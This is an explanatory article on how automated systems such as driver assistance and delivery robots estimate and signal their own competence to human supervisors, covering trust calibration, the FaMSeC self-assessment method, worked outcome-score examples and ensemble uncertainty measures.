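# Signalling machine competence and self-confidence to human supervisors

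## What human supervisors need to know about a machine's competence

Some automated systems estimate how well they are likely to perform a task and pass that estimate to the person supervising them. The estimate is called machine self-confidence, and any message that conveys it to a person is a confidence signal. For example, a car might show a bar on the dashboard that shrinks as its cameras lose the lane markings, or a delivery robot might report before setting out that it has a poor chance of reaching the customer. Both estimates concern competence, which is how well a system can do a given task in given conditions, measured against a stated standard. These qualifiers matter because a car that keeps its lane well on a dry motorway may do so very badly in a snowstorm.

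Such signals are part of supervisory control, in which a person, the supervisor, sets an automated system to work, watches it and steps in when it cannot cope. Engineers borrowed the term from management, where a director gives employees jobs, hears how the work is going and decides what to change. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. A confidence signal mostly helps the supervisor decide how closely to monitor the system and when to intervene.

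People judge a colleague's abilities quickly, often from a single piece of work. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that this skill does not carry over to machines, which often succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. They add that autonomous systems generally cannot assess or communicate their own limits, although people expect this of anyone they work with. Confidence signals are an attempt to communicate such an assessment. But the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an assessment of competence is correct, so a supervisor's perception of the machine's competence may differ from its actual competence.

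### Watching all the time, or waiting for a call

Driving has the clearest division between kinds of supervision. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), by who does which part of the driving (*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, 2021).

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed. The driver does the rest, above all watching for and responding to objects and events, because a Level 2 system cannot recognise or handle some events. The driver also decides whether conditions suit the system and takes over immediately when they no longer do. In a public chart, SAE International (2021) tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features".

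At Level 3, the system does all of the driving while it is on, and the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, which is an alert to resume control immediately. The system must detect when it is failing or about to reach one of its limits, and issue the request early enough for the driver to act. The driver is still responsible for noticing some problems that may not trigger a request, such as, in SAE International's example, a broken suspension part.

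The limits can cover road type, weather, lighting and the presence of lane markings. SAE calls these limits together the operational design domain, and each one the manufacturer declares is a system boundary. Manufacturers design Level 3 systems to monitor their own boundaries and stay inside them. Level 2 systems are not expected to do this, so they may keep steering in conditions they were not designed for, and the driver has to notice when this happens.

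The levels of driving automation record how the manufacturer has chosen to divide roles between driver and system, not how competent the system is, so nobody can work out a system's level from how well it drives. Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro can take a car from start to destination through city streets. Yet DeMattia reported in November 2026, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, that Mercedes still calls it Level 2, so the driver has to pay attention and keep hands on the wheel. According to S&P Global Mobility, many carmakers have shied away from Level 3, and the industry has come to treat an enhanced Level 2, "L2+", as a goal in itself. If that continues, many drivers will spend a lot of time supervising systems that rarely seem to need supervision.

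### Mode confusion, and failures within the right mode

An expectation gap is the difference between what the supervisor expects the automation to do and what it does. The best-studied kind is mode confusion, which arises because the supervisor is wrong about which mode the automation is in or how that mode behaves.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, was approaching Strasbourg. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case history by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot accepted a descent command as either an angle or a vertical speed. Pilots entered both with the same knob, read both in the same small window, and switched between the two modes with a pushbutton. The window would have shown "-3.3" in angle mode and "-33", meaning 3,300 feet per minute, in vertical speed mode.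 The aircraft began descending at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

Investigators never proved the mode error. The French Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022), in the English text on the FAA's website, rates a misunderstanding over the vertical mode, or a mistake in setting the value, as "quite probable" and a fault in the control unit as "very improbable". Whatever the cause, the crew did not notice that the aircraft was descending at four times the intended rate of roughly 800 feet per minute. The Commission attributed this to a combination of factors, including weak cross-checking between the pilots, a sudden increase in workload, attention fixed on lining up with the runway, and instruments that did not give a strong enough warning. The aircraft also had no ground proximity alarm, which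 Air Inter had earlier declined to fit after trials produced many nuisance alerts.

The name of the active mode would have appeared right beside the figures, which is uncomfortable for anyone designing a new signal. The Commission judged in its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022) that crews who only glanced at such displays could form "a wrong mental picture" of the automation. After the accident, two zeros were added to the window, so the same vertical speed now reads "-3300".

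Air Inter 148 was an extreme case, but errors commonly go unseen in the same way. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on simulator studies, incident reports and conversations with pilots. They found that crews generally discover they have misunderstood the automation from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from displays about the automation. By then there may be little time to recover.

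Analysts look for mode confusion by comparing two descriptions, one of how the machine behaves and one of how its user thinks it behaves. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, has a computer search every sequence of events for a point where the two differ. To keep the search manageable, Rushby includes the changes from one mode to another but leaves out the details of what the system does within each mode. This is sensible for finding mode errors, but the method, used this way, will not find failures that depend on those details.

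A supervisor may know what a machine is trying to do but not how well it is about to do it, and a confidence signal is meant to fill that gap. For example, a driver on a motorway has lane centring switched on, and the car has kept its lane for an hour. The indicator is green, and the driver knows what green means. Then the fog thickens, or the car reaches a stretch where the lane markings are worn. The mode has not changed, but the system may lose the lane within the next few hundred metres. If it does so without an alert, that is a silent failure. The driver can see the fog but not how much it affects this particular set of sensors. Fog droplets scatter the pulses of lidar, the laser ranging that some vehicles use, as Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues note in *Automation Transparency*. Worn markings that a person would hardly notice may also severely impair a camera's ability to track the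 lane.

### Trust that fits the machine

How a supervisor handles that ignorance depends a good deal on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the belief-based feeling that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, without fully determining it. A driver may trust a system and still leave it off because switching it on is too much bother. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which the person holds, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system in a given context. Good supervision needs trust to match trustworthiness, and Lee and See describe this match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

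Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's actual competence. If a satnav's arrival times are usually right to within ten minutes, a driver who allows ten minutes to spare is well calibrated. A driver who allows no spare time overtrusts the satnav, and one who sets off an hour early distrusts it. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. As an example of distrust, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

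Resolution is how finely a person distinguishes levels of competence when deciding how much to trust a machine. Weather forecasts are good for tomorrow and poor for ten days ahead. Someone who considers both "fairly reliable" has low resolution, because a large difference in accuracy makes little difference to how much they trust each forecast.

Specificity is the degree to which trust varies with particular functions or moments. Phone dictation may transcribe ordinary sentences well but get surnames wrong. A user who checks only the surnames shows high functional specificity, because their trust varies with the function. If the same user checks more carefully when dictating beside a busy road, their trust also has high temporal specificity, because it follows the system's competence from moment to moment.

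When conditions change, a supervisor's expectations need to change with the machine's competence, a property called temporal specificity. Good calibration on average is not a substitute. In an invented example, a lane-centring system loses the lane once every 1,000 kilometres in clear weather and once every 20 kilometres in fog, and 2% of the distance driven is in fog. Over 100,000 kilometres, it fails 98 times in clear weather and 100 times in fog, so about half the failures happen in fog. A driver who expects one failure about every 500 kilometres is right on average but underestimates the failure rate in fog by a factor of 25.

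Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust in automation: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An owner's manual can explain the purpose and some of the process. A confidence signal provides performance information, updated for the stretch of road ahead.

Trust affects safety largely because it affects what people pay attention to. People choose where to look partly according to their goals and what they already know, so a driver who trusts the car plans to look at something other than the road. Kunze and colleagues link this to situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on nearby, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. A driver who has paid less attention to the road has less situation awareness when the automation fails. A long run of faultless performance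 makes this worse by encouraging complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it has seemed reliable.

Trust that better matches the machine's competence would help, but Kunze and colleagues point to a limit. When automation is highly reliable, looking away is reasonable most of the time, so even a supervisor with appropriate trust will sometimes be looking away when they need to be watching. They conclude that systems should ideally also draw attention back in critical situations, without so many false alarms that people stop responding. A confidence signal may therefore need to both inform the supervisor's trust and interrupt the supervisor, and a design that does one well could easily do the other badly.

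### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the signal closes the expectation gap. It would give supervisors information that no mode indicator provides, so their trust would start to match the system's competence and they would pay more attention when they trusted it less. They would then already be looking at the road when the system failed. Kunze and colleagues found a similar pattern in a driving simulator with 34 participants. Drivers who saw a dashboard heartbeat that quickened as fog thickened took over more safely than drivers without the display.

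The rival hypothesis is that the signal gives users one more thing to misread. Air Inter's crew had a correct mode indication in front of them, and the pilots whom Woods and Sarter studied mostly learned of trouble from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the panel. A confidence reading is more abstract than a mode name. To interpret a reading of 70 per cent, a driver must know what it measures, over what distance and by whose standard. Some drivers may stop watching the road when the reading is high. Reading the display also takes effort, and the heartbeat display raised drivers' workload and interfered with their other task. That display followed the fog exactly because the experimenters tied it to visibility, but a system's own estimate can be wrong, which is why Pagliarani and colleagues want such estimates checked against observed accuracy.

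Each hypothesis could hold for some signals or some people. Lee and See report that some people's trust shifts a lot as automation gets better or worse, while other people's hardly moves. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour, and whether drivers like a display is a poor guide to how they will behave. If the signal closes the gap, supervisors who have it should watch more closely and take over better when competence is low, and should still catch the failures the signal misses. If supervisors misread the signal, they will do no better than people without it, and probably worse when it is late, ambiguous or mistaken.

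A good or bad result can come from any link in the chain that runs from the machine to the supervisor's hands:

1. The estimate: the system computes how likely it is to succeed, and the figure may be inaccurate or may leave out the uncertainty that matters.
2. The threshold: a designer chooses the value at which the estimate sets off an alert, trading missed failures against false alarms.
3. The display: the estimate becomes a warning, a bar, a number or a sentence, with more or less detail.
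4. The channel: the message reaches the supervisor through sight, hearing or touch, and competes there with everything else.
5. The human response: the supervisor notices the message or doesn't, interprets it, and then watches, takes over or carries on as before.

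## How an autonomous system estimates whether it can do a task

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is one of the most detailed methods for estimating whether an autonomous system can do a task. Israelsen and colleagues built it for software that plans a series of actions under uncertainty. Such software needs a model of its task to plan, and FaMSeC reuses that model to forecast how well the plan is likely to turn out.

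### The task as a Markov decision process

The running example is a driverless truck that carries doughnuts across a network of roads while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay where it is. Roadside sensors indicate where the gang might be. A human dispatcher, who does not know how the software works, decides before each trip whether to send the truck or cancel.

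The software treats this as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The states are all the combinations of where the truck is and where the gang is. The actions are the truck's possible moves. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. For example, a truck that attempts a left turn might end up on the intended road 70% of the time. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't also depend on how the truck got there. The reward is a number assigned to each outcome, in this example −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck and +1,000 if the truck arrives safely.

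A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a solver is an algorithm that looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Solvers usually give later rewards somewhat less weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its full value. A solver can find the best policy exactly on a small map, but this takes too long on a large one, so the software uses an approximation, for instance by simulating a limited number of moves ahead from the truck's current position.

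Israelsen and colleagues define an agent's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of it so that it can carry out tasks to a desired standard. The evaluator could be the dispatcher, an engineer, a city official or another piece of software. A competence standard is the evaluator's benchmark, such as a delivery time, an acceptable share of damaged doughnuts or a number of police tickets. In one of their examples, a full statement of competence is that the truck can avoid the gang over 80 kilometres while carrying 200 kilograms of doughnuts, at up to 50 kilometres per hour, with the sensors between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius.

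### Five factors, two of them worked out

FaMSeC divides self-confidence into five factors:

1. Outcome assessment: if the truck follows its policy, how do the likely results compare with the standard?
2. Solver quality: how good is the policy, given that the solver had to approximate?
3. Model quality: how well does the model match what happens on real roads?
4. Alignment with user intent: do the states, actions and rewards capture what the user wants?
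5. Past experience: what do earlier trips, by this truck or others, suggest about this one?

Different changes should affect different factors. Adding a stop far from the destination lowers outcome assessment, while running fewer simulations in the solver lowers solver quality. Dividing time and space more coarsely in the transition model lowers model quality.

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed computational implementations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. Both are calculated by taking the Markov decision process as given. The other three factors concern whether that process describes the task well. The description comes from designers' judgement and users' wishes, which are much harder to score.

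Model quality is the easiest of the three to assess. Engineers can compare logs of real trips with the transition model's predictions, and statisticians have established tests of fit for simple models. But these comparisons need logs, so a truck cannot run them before its first trip on a new road network. There is also no settled test for models that exist only as a simulator or a neural network.

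Assessing user intent involves two questions. The easier one is whether the rewards rank outcomes as the user would. Methods that infer people's preferences from their behaviour could help answer it. The harder one is whether the model includes everything the user cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can answer it.

A system that uses past experience to estimate whether it can do a task has to draw on facts that its current model may not include. Suppose fuel prices rise, so the gang stops chasing trucks and waits in ambush instead. Another company's trucks may have already encountered these ambushes, but the software needs a way to recognise that their experience applies to its own trip.

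### Outcome assessment, step by step

The solver has already computed an expected total reward, but FaMSeC instead compares outcomes with a separate standard, which the evaluator can set after the policy exists. One reason is that an average doesn't show the spread of outcomes, so a steady run of mediocre trips can have the same average as a mixture of fast deliveries and captures. The reward numbers are also partly arbitrary. Designers adjust them until the truck behaves sensibly, and doubling every reward would double the expected total without changing the truck's route.

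The software first simulates many trips. Each one begins from the truck's actual starting position and follows the policy, and at every step the next state is drawn at random from the transition model. The software records an outcome, *z*, for each trip, such as the total reward without discounting. These outcomes give an estimated probability distribution, written *f̂(z)*.

The evaluator supplies *z\**, the minimum acceptable outcome. The software then works out how far outcomes exceed the standard on average, counting any trip below the standard as zero. This is the upper partial moment (UPM). The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, counting any trip above the standard as zero. The ratio of the two is

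$$\frac{\text{UPM}}{\text{LPM}} = \frac{\int_{z^*}^{+\infty} (z - z^*)\,\hat{f}(z)\,dz}{\int_{-\infty}^{z^*} (z^* - z)\,\hat{f}(z)\,dz}$$

Since this ratio can run from zero to infinity, a last step squeezes it into a score between −1 and +1, the outcome indicator:

$$I_O = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-k \log(\text{UPM}/\text{LPM})}} - 1 = \frac{\text{UPM}^k - \text{LPM}^k}{\text{UPM}^k + \text{LPM}^k}$$

The constant *k* sets how sharply the score changes when gains and shortfalls are nearly balanced. With *k* = 1, the score is the average gain minus the average shortfall, divided by their sum.

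Here is the calculation for five invented trips, using the rewards above. A real assessment would use hundreds or thousands.

| Simulated trip | Total reward | Margin, standard of 0 | Margin, standard of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 2 steps on the road | 800 | +800 | +300 |
| Arrives after 3 steps | 700 | +700 | +200 |
| Arrives after 4 steps | 600 | +600 | +100 |
| Arrives after 5 steps | 500 | +500 | 0 |
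| Gang catches the truck after 1 step | −1,100 | −1,100 | −1,600 |
| Average gain (UPM) | | 520 | 120 |
| Average shortfall (LPM) | | 220 | 320 |
| Outcome indicator | | +0.41 | −0.45 |

The truck must arrive within ten steps to meet a standard of 0 and within five to meet a standard of 500. Both columns use the same truck, map and simulated trips, and the truck arrives four times out of five. The software's assessment still changes from fairly confident to fairly unconfident because the evaluator set a higher standard.

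The score is therefore not a probability of success, as Israelsen and colleagues point out. A dispatcher could easily mistake a score of 0.41 for a 41% chance of arriving, when the simulated chance is 80%. The researchers translated the scores into words for their trials with people.

The formula also gives a score of exactly +1 whenever every simulated trip beats the standard, even slightly. A small batch of simulations could produce that score just because none of them included a rare capture. Very different gambles can also get the same score, though most dispatchers would want to tell them apart. A truck that gains 100 nine times out of ten and loses 300 the tenth time scores 0.5, and so does one that loses about 33 nine times out of ten and gains 900 the tenth time.

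When Israelsen and colleagues simulated a typical delivery problem 10,000 times, the gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of the runs, and the score was negative. The truck was already following the best possible policy, so the low score reflected a hard map and a bad starting position. The score was −1 on a map where the truck had no way past the gang, and it rose on maps with more escape routes.

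### Solver quality and the trusted solver

A low outcome score can also come from poor planning. On the map with the most escape routes, Israelsen and colleagues ran a policy from a solver that had not converged. Every simulated trip ended with a negative reward, so outcome assessment gave −1, which was correct for this policy. But a dispatcher who saw only that score might blame the map and cancel the trip, when it would be better to give the solver more time.

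Solver quality is meant to distinguish these cases. FaMSeC compares the software's policy with the results of a trusted solver, a slower algorithm that needs more time and memory than are available on the truck. Comparing it with the best possible policy would be ideal, but if the software had that policy, it would not need an approximation.

The trusted solver cannot run during deliveries either, so engineers run it in advance on training problems and simulate the rewards it earns on each. Then they train a surrogate model to predict the trusted solver's rewards on a new problem from features such as the number of junctions. Here the surrogate was a pair of neural networks, trained on 341 randomly generated road networks, that predicted the average reward and its uncertainty.

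On the day, the truck's own solver produces a policy and simulates it to get a distribution of rewards. The software then measures how far this distribution is from the surrogate's prediction, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. FaMSeC adds a sign to show which solver did better. It also scales the distance by the range of rewards in the training problems, because the difference between rewards of 1 and 2 matters little if rewards elsewhere run from −1,000 to 1,000. The final score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the truck's solver matches the trusted one.

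Some of the results would surprise anyone who assumes that more planning always helps. On a map with 13 junctions, solvers that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked 9 ahead. On a map with 45 junctions the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and solvers that looked 7 or 10 ahead did badly. But a solver that looked just one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead. The researchers suggest that moderate foresight made the truck hesitate to avoid the gang, and it lost reward by loitering. (They compared the solvers directly here and used the surrogate in other experiments.)

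A score of 1 means only that the truck plans as well as the trusted solver would. If that solver is mediocre on this kind of map, so is the truck. The method also assumes that each set of rewards can be summarised by its average and spread, which is crude when the rewards form two clumps, one for arrivals and one for captures. Israelsen and colleagues concede that this assumption "can sometimes be a stretch".

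### Before, during and after the task

The assessments described so far are made before the truck leaves, which suits a dispatcher deciding whether to send it. An assessment made during the trip can account for new information, such as a closed road. One made afterwards can help the owner decide whether the software needs an upgrade. Both can use records of what happened as well as simulations. A driver supervising a moving car mostly needs the assessment made during the trip, since an estimate from the start becomes outdated.

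To save computation, the robot in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) reruns its forecast only after a surprise. At each step, the software compares the sensor readings with the forecast by computing a surprise index, which is the total probability of all possible observations less likely than the actual one. If the index drops below 0.05, the software makes a new forecast from the robot's present position and reports a new confidence level.

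They tested this on a simulated robot that delivered cargo to one of three places across a field of craters and dust. The robot headed for whichever place had the highest confidence score. While the map stayed accurate, a single forecast at the start worked as well as surprise-triggered updates, and both beat choosing a destination at random. The researchers then moved the obstacles at the tenth step without updating the robot's map. Across 100 attempts per method, the robot with surprise-triggered updates completed significantly more deliveries than the one with a single forecast. In a separate test, confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished. The experiment shows that the estimates carried useful information, but it doesn't show what a human supervisor would have done with them, because the robot used them itself.

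### Learning competence from the supervisor

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a competence-aware system, which learns its limits from how people respond to it. The system can carry out an action at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person does the job by hand. At the second, the system must ask for approval before it acts. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can override it. At the highest, it acts with nobody watching.

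The system uses each approval, refusal, override or uneventful action to update its estimate of how people will respond in that kind of situation. It then picks the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, which includes the time it takes from people. It must ask a human for permission before trying a level that is not currently allowed.

In one simulation, a campus delivery robot had to learn which crossings it could use and which doors it could open. The doors came in three colours, whose meanings varied between buildings. On its first run, the robot asked for approval of 45.8% of its actions. By the 150th run of the same delivery, it had stopped asking, leaving 12.5% of the actions to people and doing the other 87.5% unsupervised. Reaching that point took about 275 human responses, all from help that people were giving anyway.

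Basich and colleagues define competence differently, as the most efficient level of autonomy the system could use if it knew perfectly how its particular supervisor would respond. Competence in this sense is a property of the person and the machine together, and they accept that a supervisor who misjudges the machine can reduce it. They also assume that the supervisor is consistent and comes to know the system well. A complacent supervisor would break that assumption, because someone who has stopped watching rarely overrides the system, and the system could treat the lack of overrides as evidence that it should have more autonomy.

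Other errors make the system too cautious. Suppose a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and cannot tell them apart. Its supervisor's feedback will then appear random even when it is correct, and the robot may end up consulting the supervisor often. Frequent requests are a nuisance, but they are safer than unjustified confidence.

A competence-aware system signals its limits to people mostly by asking for help. Israelsen and colleagues add that competence-aware methods tune a system to a single task, whereas FaMSeC is meant to describe competence across a range of tasks.

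### DARPA's programme

*Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), from the American military's research agency DARPA, announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. The programme aimed to develop learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and describe it to the people working with them. Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

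Zhou said the passenger could then make an informed decision, but that is harder than it sounds. If the second car's figure came from one mistake in 99 attempts under similar conditions, its true accuracy would almost certainly be above 90%, making it the better choice. I suspect many passengers would still pick the more experienced car.

In its call for research proposals, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, DARPA asked for systems that remember the conditions they have encountered, summarise their behaviour as strategies ("IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly") and turn both into statements people can understand. The plan was then to demonstrate these systems on military platforms. Four companies won contracts worth $20.9 million in total, and DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete.

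One of the four, BAE Systems, published some results. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, and a second system that predicted how well the network would do in rain, snow, dusk or darkness. The second system identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected performance. It predicted which internal strategy the network would use 90% of the time, or 100% when it could give a spread of likely strategies, which is easier. Its score for predicting the quality of the network's performance was 80% when it used a broad summary of the conditions and 99% when it used all the detail it had learned. The lower score matters because a driver glancing at a dashboard will get something closer to the summary.

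These are good figures, but all 80,000 images came from one simulator. Planer and Sierchio also define reliability as how often the network meets the operator's requirements, but they report no result for it.

*Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022), also funded by DARPA, deals with robots that have no ready-made model of their task. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a situation would unfold, and used its simulations to produce statements such as "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds".

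The forecasts were graded with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. For a simulated arm pushing a ball to a target, the model scored 0.088, while a network that made a single fixed forecast scored 0.162. The model did less well at forecasting whether a cart could keep a pole upright, scoring 0.145, but the fixed-forecast network scored 0.312.

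### When the model is wrong

The main weakness of FaMSeC is that its forecasts come from the system's own model of the world. Suppose that, in the five invented trips, the gang now waits in ambush but the model still has it roaming the roads. The trips worth 600 and 500 now end in capture, at −1,100 each. With a standard of 0, the true score drops to −0.38, but the software still reports +0.41. Running 10,000 simulations instead of five would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

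Solver quality would not reveal the error, because the truck's solver and the trusted solver both plan with the same model. Neither accounts for the ambush, so the score could stay close to 1. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) state that work on these two factors has assumed the others are ideal, as if the model described the task perfectly.

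Israelsen and colleagues compare the danger to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate their ability. They see two partial safeguards in FaMSeC. First, the evaluator sets the standard from outside, but this does not help with the ambush, because the outcomes compared with that standard still come from the model. Second, a low score for model quality should cast doubt on a high score for outcomes. That would help a lot, but model quality is one of the three factors without a detailed implementation.

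The surprise index that Conlon and colleagues use is a simple check on the robot's model, and their experiment is the best evidence here that a stale model does harm and that a machine can partly correct for it. But the error they tested was fairly easy to correct. The model had the right rules of movement and lacked only the new positions of the obstacles, so a new forecast was likely to be good once the sensors had detected them. If the model had been wrong about how the robot moves through dust, each surprise would have triggered a new forecast with the same mistake. The trigger also compared only the numbers of craters and dust zones in view, so it would have missed any change that did not affect those numbers.

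Another defence is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that they have not learned enough. Acharya and colleagues acknowledged that their ball-pushing model captured the randomness in a situation but not the gaps in its own learning. *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) then presented preliminary methods for estimating both with a group of models. Engineers can also use the Brier score to compare past forecasts with real results. This catches errors of any kind, but only after enough trips have gone wrong.

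FaMSeC has a further limitation for driver assistance, because it assesses decisions and assumes that perception works. In fog, a car's decision to stay in its lane is sound, but its cameras may lose sight of the lane. Unless the designers have modelled how fog affects the cameras, the confidence score could stay high until the car drifts. BAE's system comes closer to what a driver needs, since it links errors in reading images to conditions such as darkness. Its designers also intend it to detect images unlike those it was trained on, but Planer and Sierchio report no separate test of that ability.

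## Two kinds of uncertainty and which one a supervisor needs

Driver assistance systems perceive the road largely with neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to identify features such as pedestrians and lane edges in camera or lidar data. Planning-based self-assessment assumes that perception is correct, so any estimate of perceptual uncertainty has to come from the perception network itself or from several networks together.

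### How a network produces an estimate

A network that classifies objects gives each possible class a score, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Training pushes an output such as 90% for "pedestrian" towards a true probability, but only for objects like those in the training set. A network trained without images of people in carnival costumes must still divide 100% among its classes when it is shown one, and it may assign nearly all of it to the wrong class.

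Networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle, need an extra part to estimate uncertainty. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) describes networks with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for how widely the true value is likely to vary around it.

A single network's answer doesn't show how much it depends on accidents of training. To find out, engineers train several copies, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and compare the outputs. Dropout, a substitute that takes less computation, runs one network many times with different parts switched off at random.

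Comparing outputs in this way lets engineers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the situation, and more training data would not remove it. A dark shape 200 metres away at dusk may be a person or a post, and the image may not contain enough detail to tell which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the system has learned, and more data could reduce it. For example, the network may be uncertain about the person in the carnival costume even when the image shows them clearly.

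The two kinds of uncertainty can be high in different parts of the same scene. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2024) tested a method for labelling every point in a lidar scan. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the boundaries between objects, and epistemic uncertainty was highest on objects of kinds missing from the training data. Fog can cause both, because it hides detail that more training can't restore and because the training data may include very little of it.

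### The entropy formula, worked through

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of yes, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This comes to 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. For an ensemble of *M* networks, where network *m* outputs *p_m* and the average output is *p̄*, total uncertainty splits into two parts:

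$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the networks' average entropy. The epistemic part, *I*, is the networks' disagreement, or mutual information. It measures how much less uncertain the prediction would be if we knew which network to believe. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split as standard for tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs and deciding when a system should decline to answer.

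Suppose four networks judge whether an object ahead is a pedestrian.

| Case | The four outputs | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Knowing which network to believe would not help in case A, because all the networks give the same answer. It would remove all of the uncertainty in case B and some of it in case C. A supervisor who saw only the average or the total could not tell the three cases apart.

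If all four networks output 0% for an actual pedestrian, every kind of uncertainty is zero and the system fails silently.

### What the supervisor might do in each case

de Jong and colleagues give the basic argument for telling people which kind they face. If a network is unsure because an object is unfamiliar, a person may well recognise it, so the system should ask one. If it is unsure because the object is hidden, a person looking at the same picture will do no better, and the remedy is a new picture.

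For a driver in case A, this would mean slowing down and watching. The shape at dusk will become clearer as the car approaches, so handing over the controls in the meantime gains little. In case B, the driver should take over, because they may recognise at a glance what the networks have never learned.

The advice for case A assumes that the driver sees only what the camera sees. de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that users often have more information than the model. When worn lane markings leave a camera's image ambiguous, a driver can follow the kerb or the car in front, so taking over could help in case A too. The advice for case B also has a weakness, since the driver may not recognise the object either.

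Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what the system can do next. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, make this point about chatbots. A chatbot cannot reduce its uncertainty about a vague question unless it asks the user what they meant. Similarly, the shape at dusk is irreducibly ambiguous in one camera frame, but the next twenty frames may make it clear.

### Whether the formula measures what it should

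All four networks in case A might output 50% because the picture is ambiguous, or because none of them has learned anything about such objects. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures disagreement between predictions more than the learner's ignorance. The aleatoric and epistemic parts must also sum to the total, which cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no question, so when aleatoric uncertainty is at its maximum, the measured epistemic uncertainty must be zero. The system could therefore advise a driver to slow down and watch even when it has learned nothing about the kind of object in view.

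Researchers also disagree about case B. Kirchhof and colleagues discuss almost the same example, in which a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations that still fit the data, because only two are left. Some researchers measure it by how far an input lies from the training data, so they would need to know what the learner had seen.

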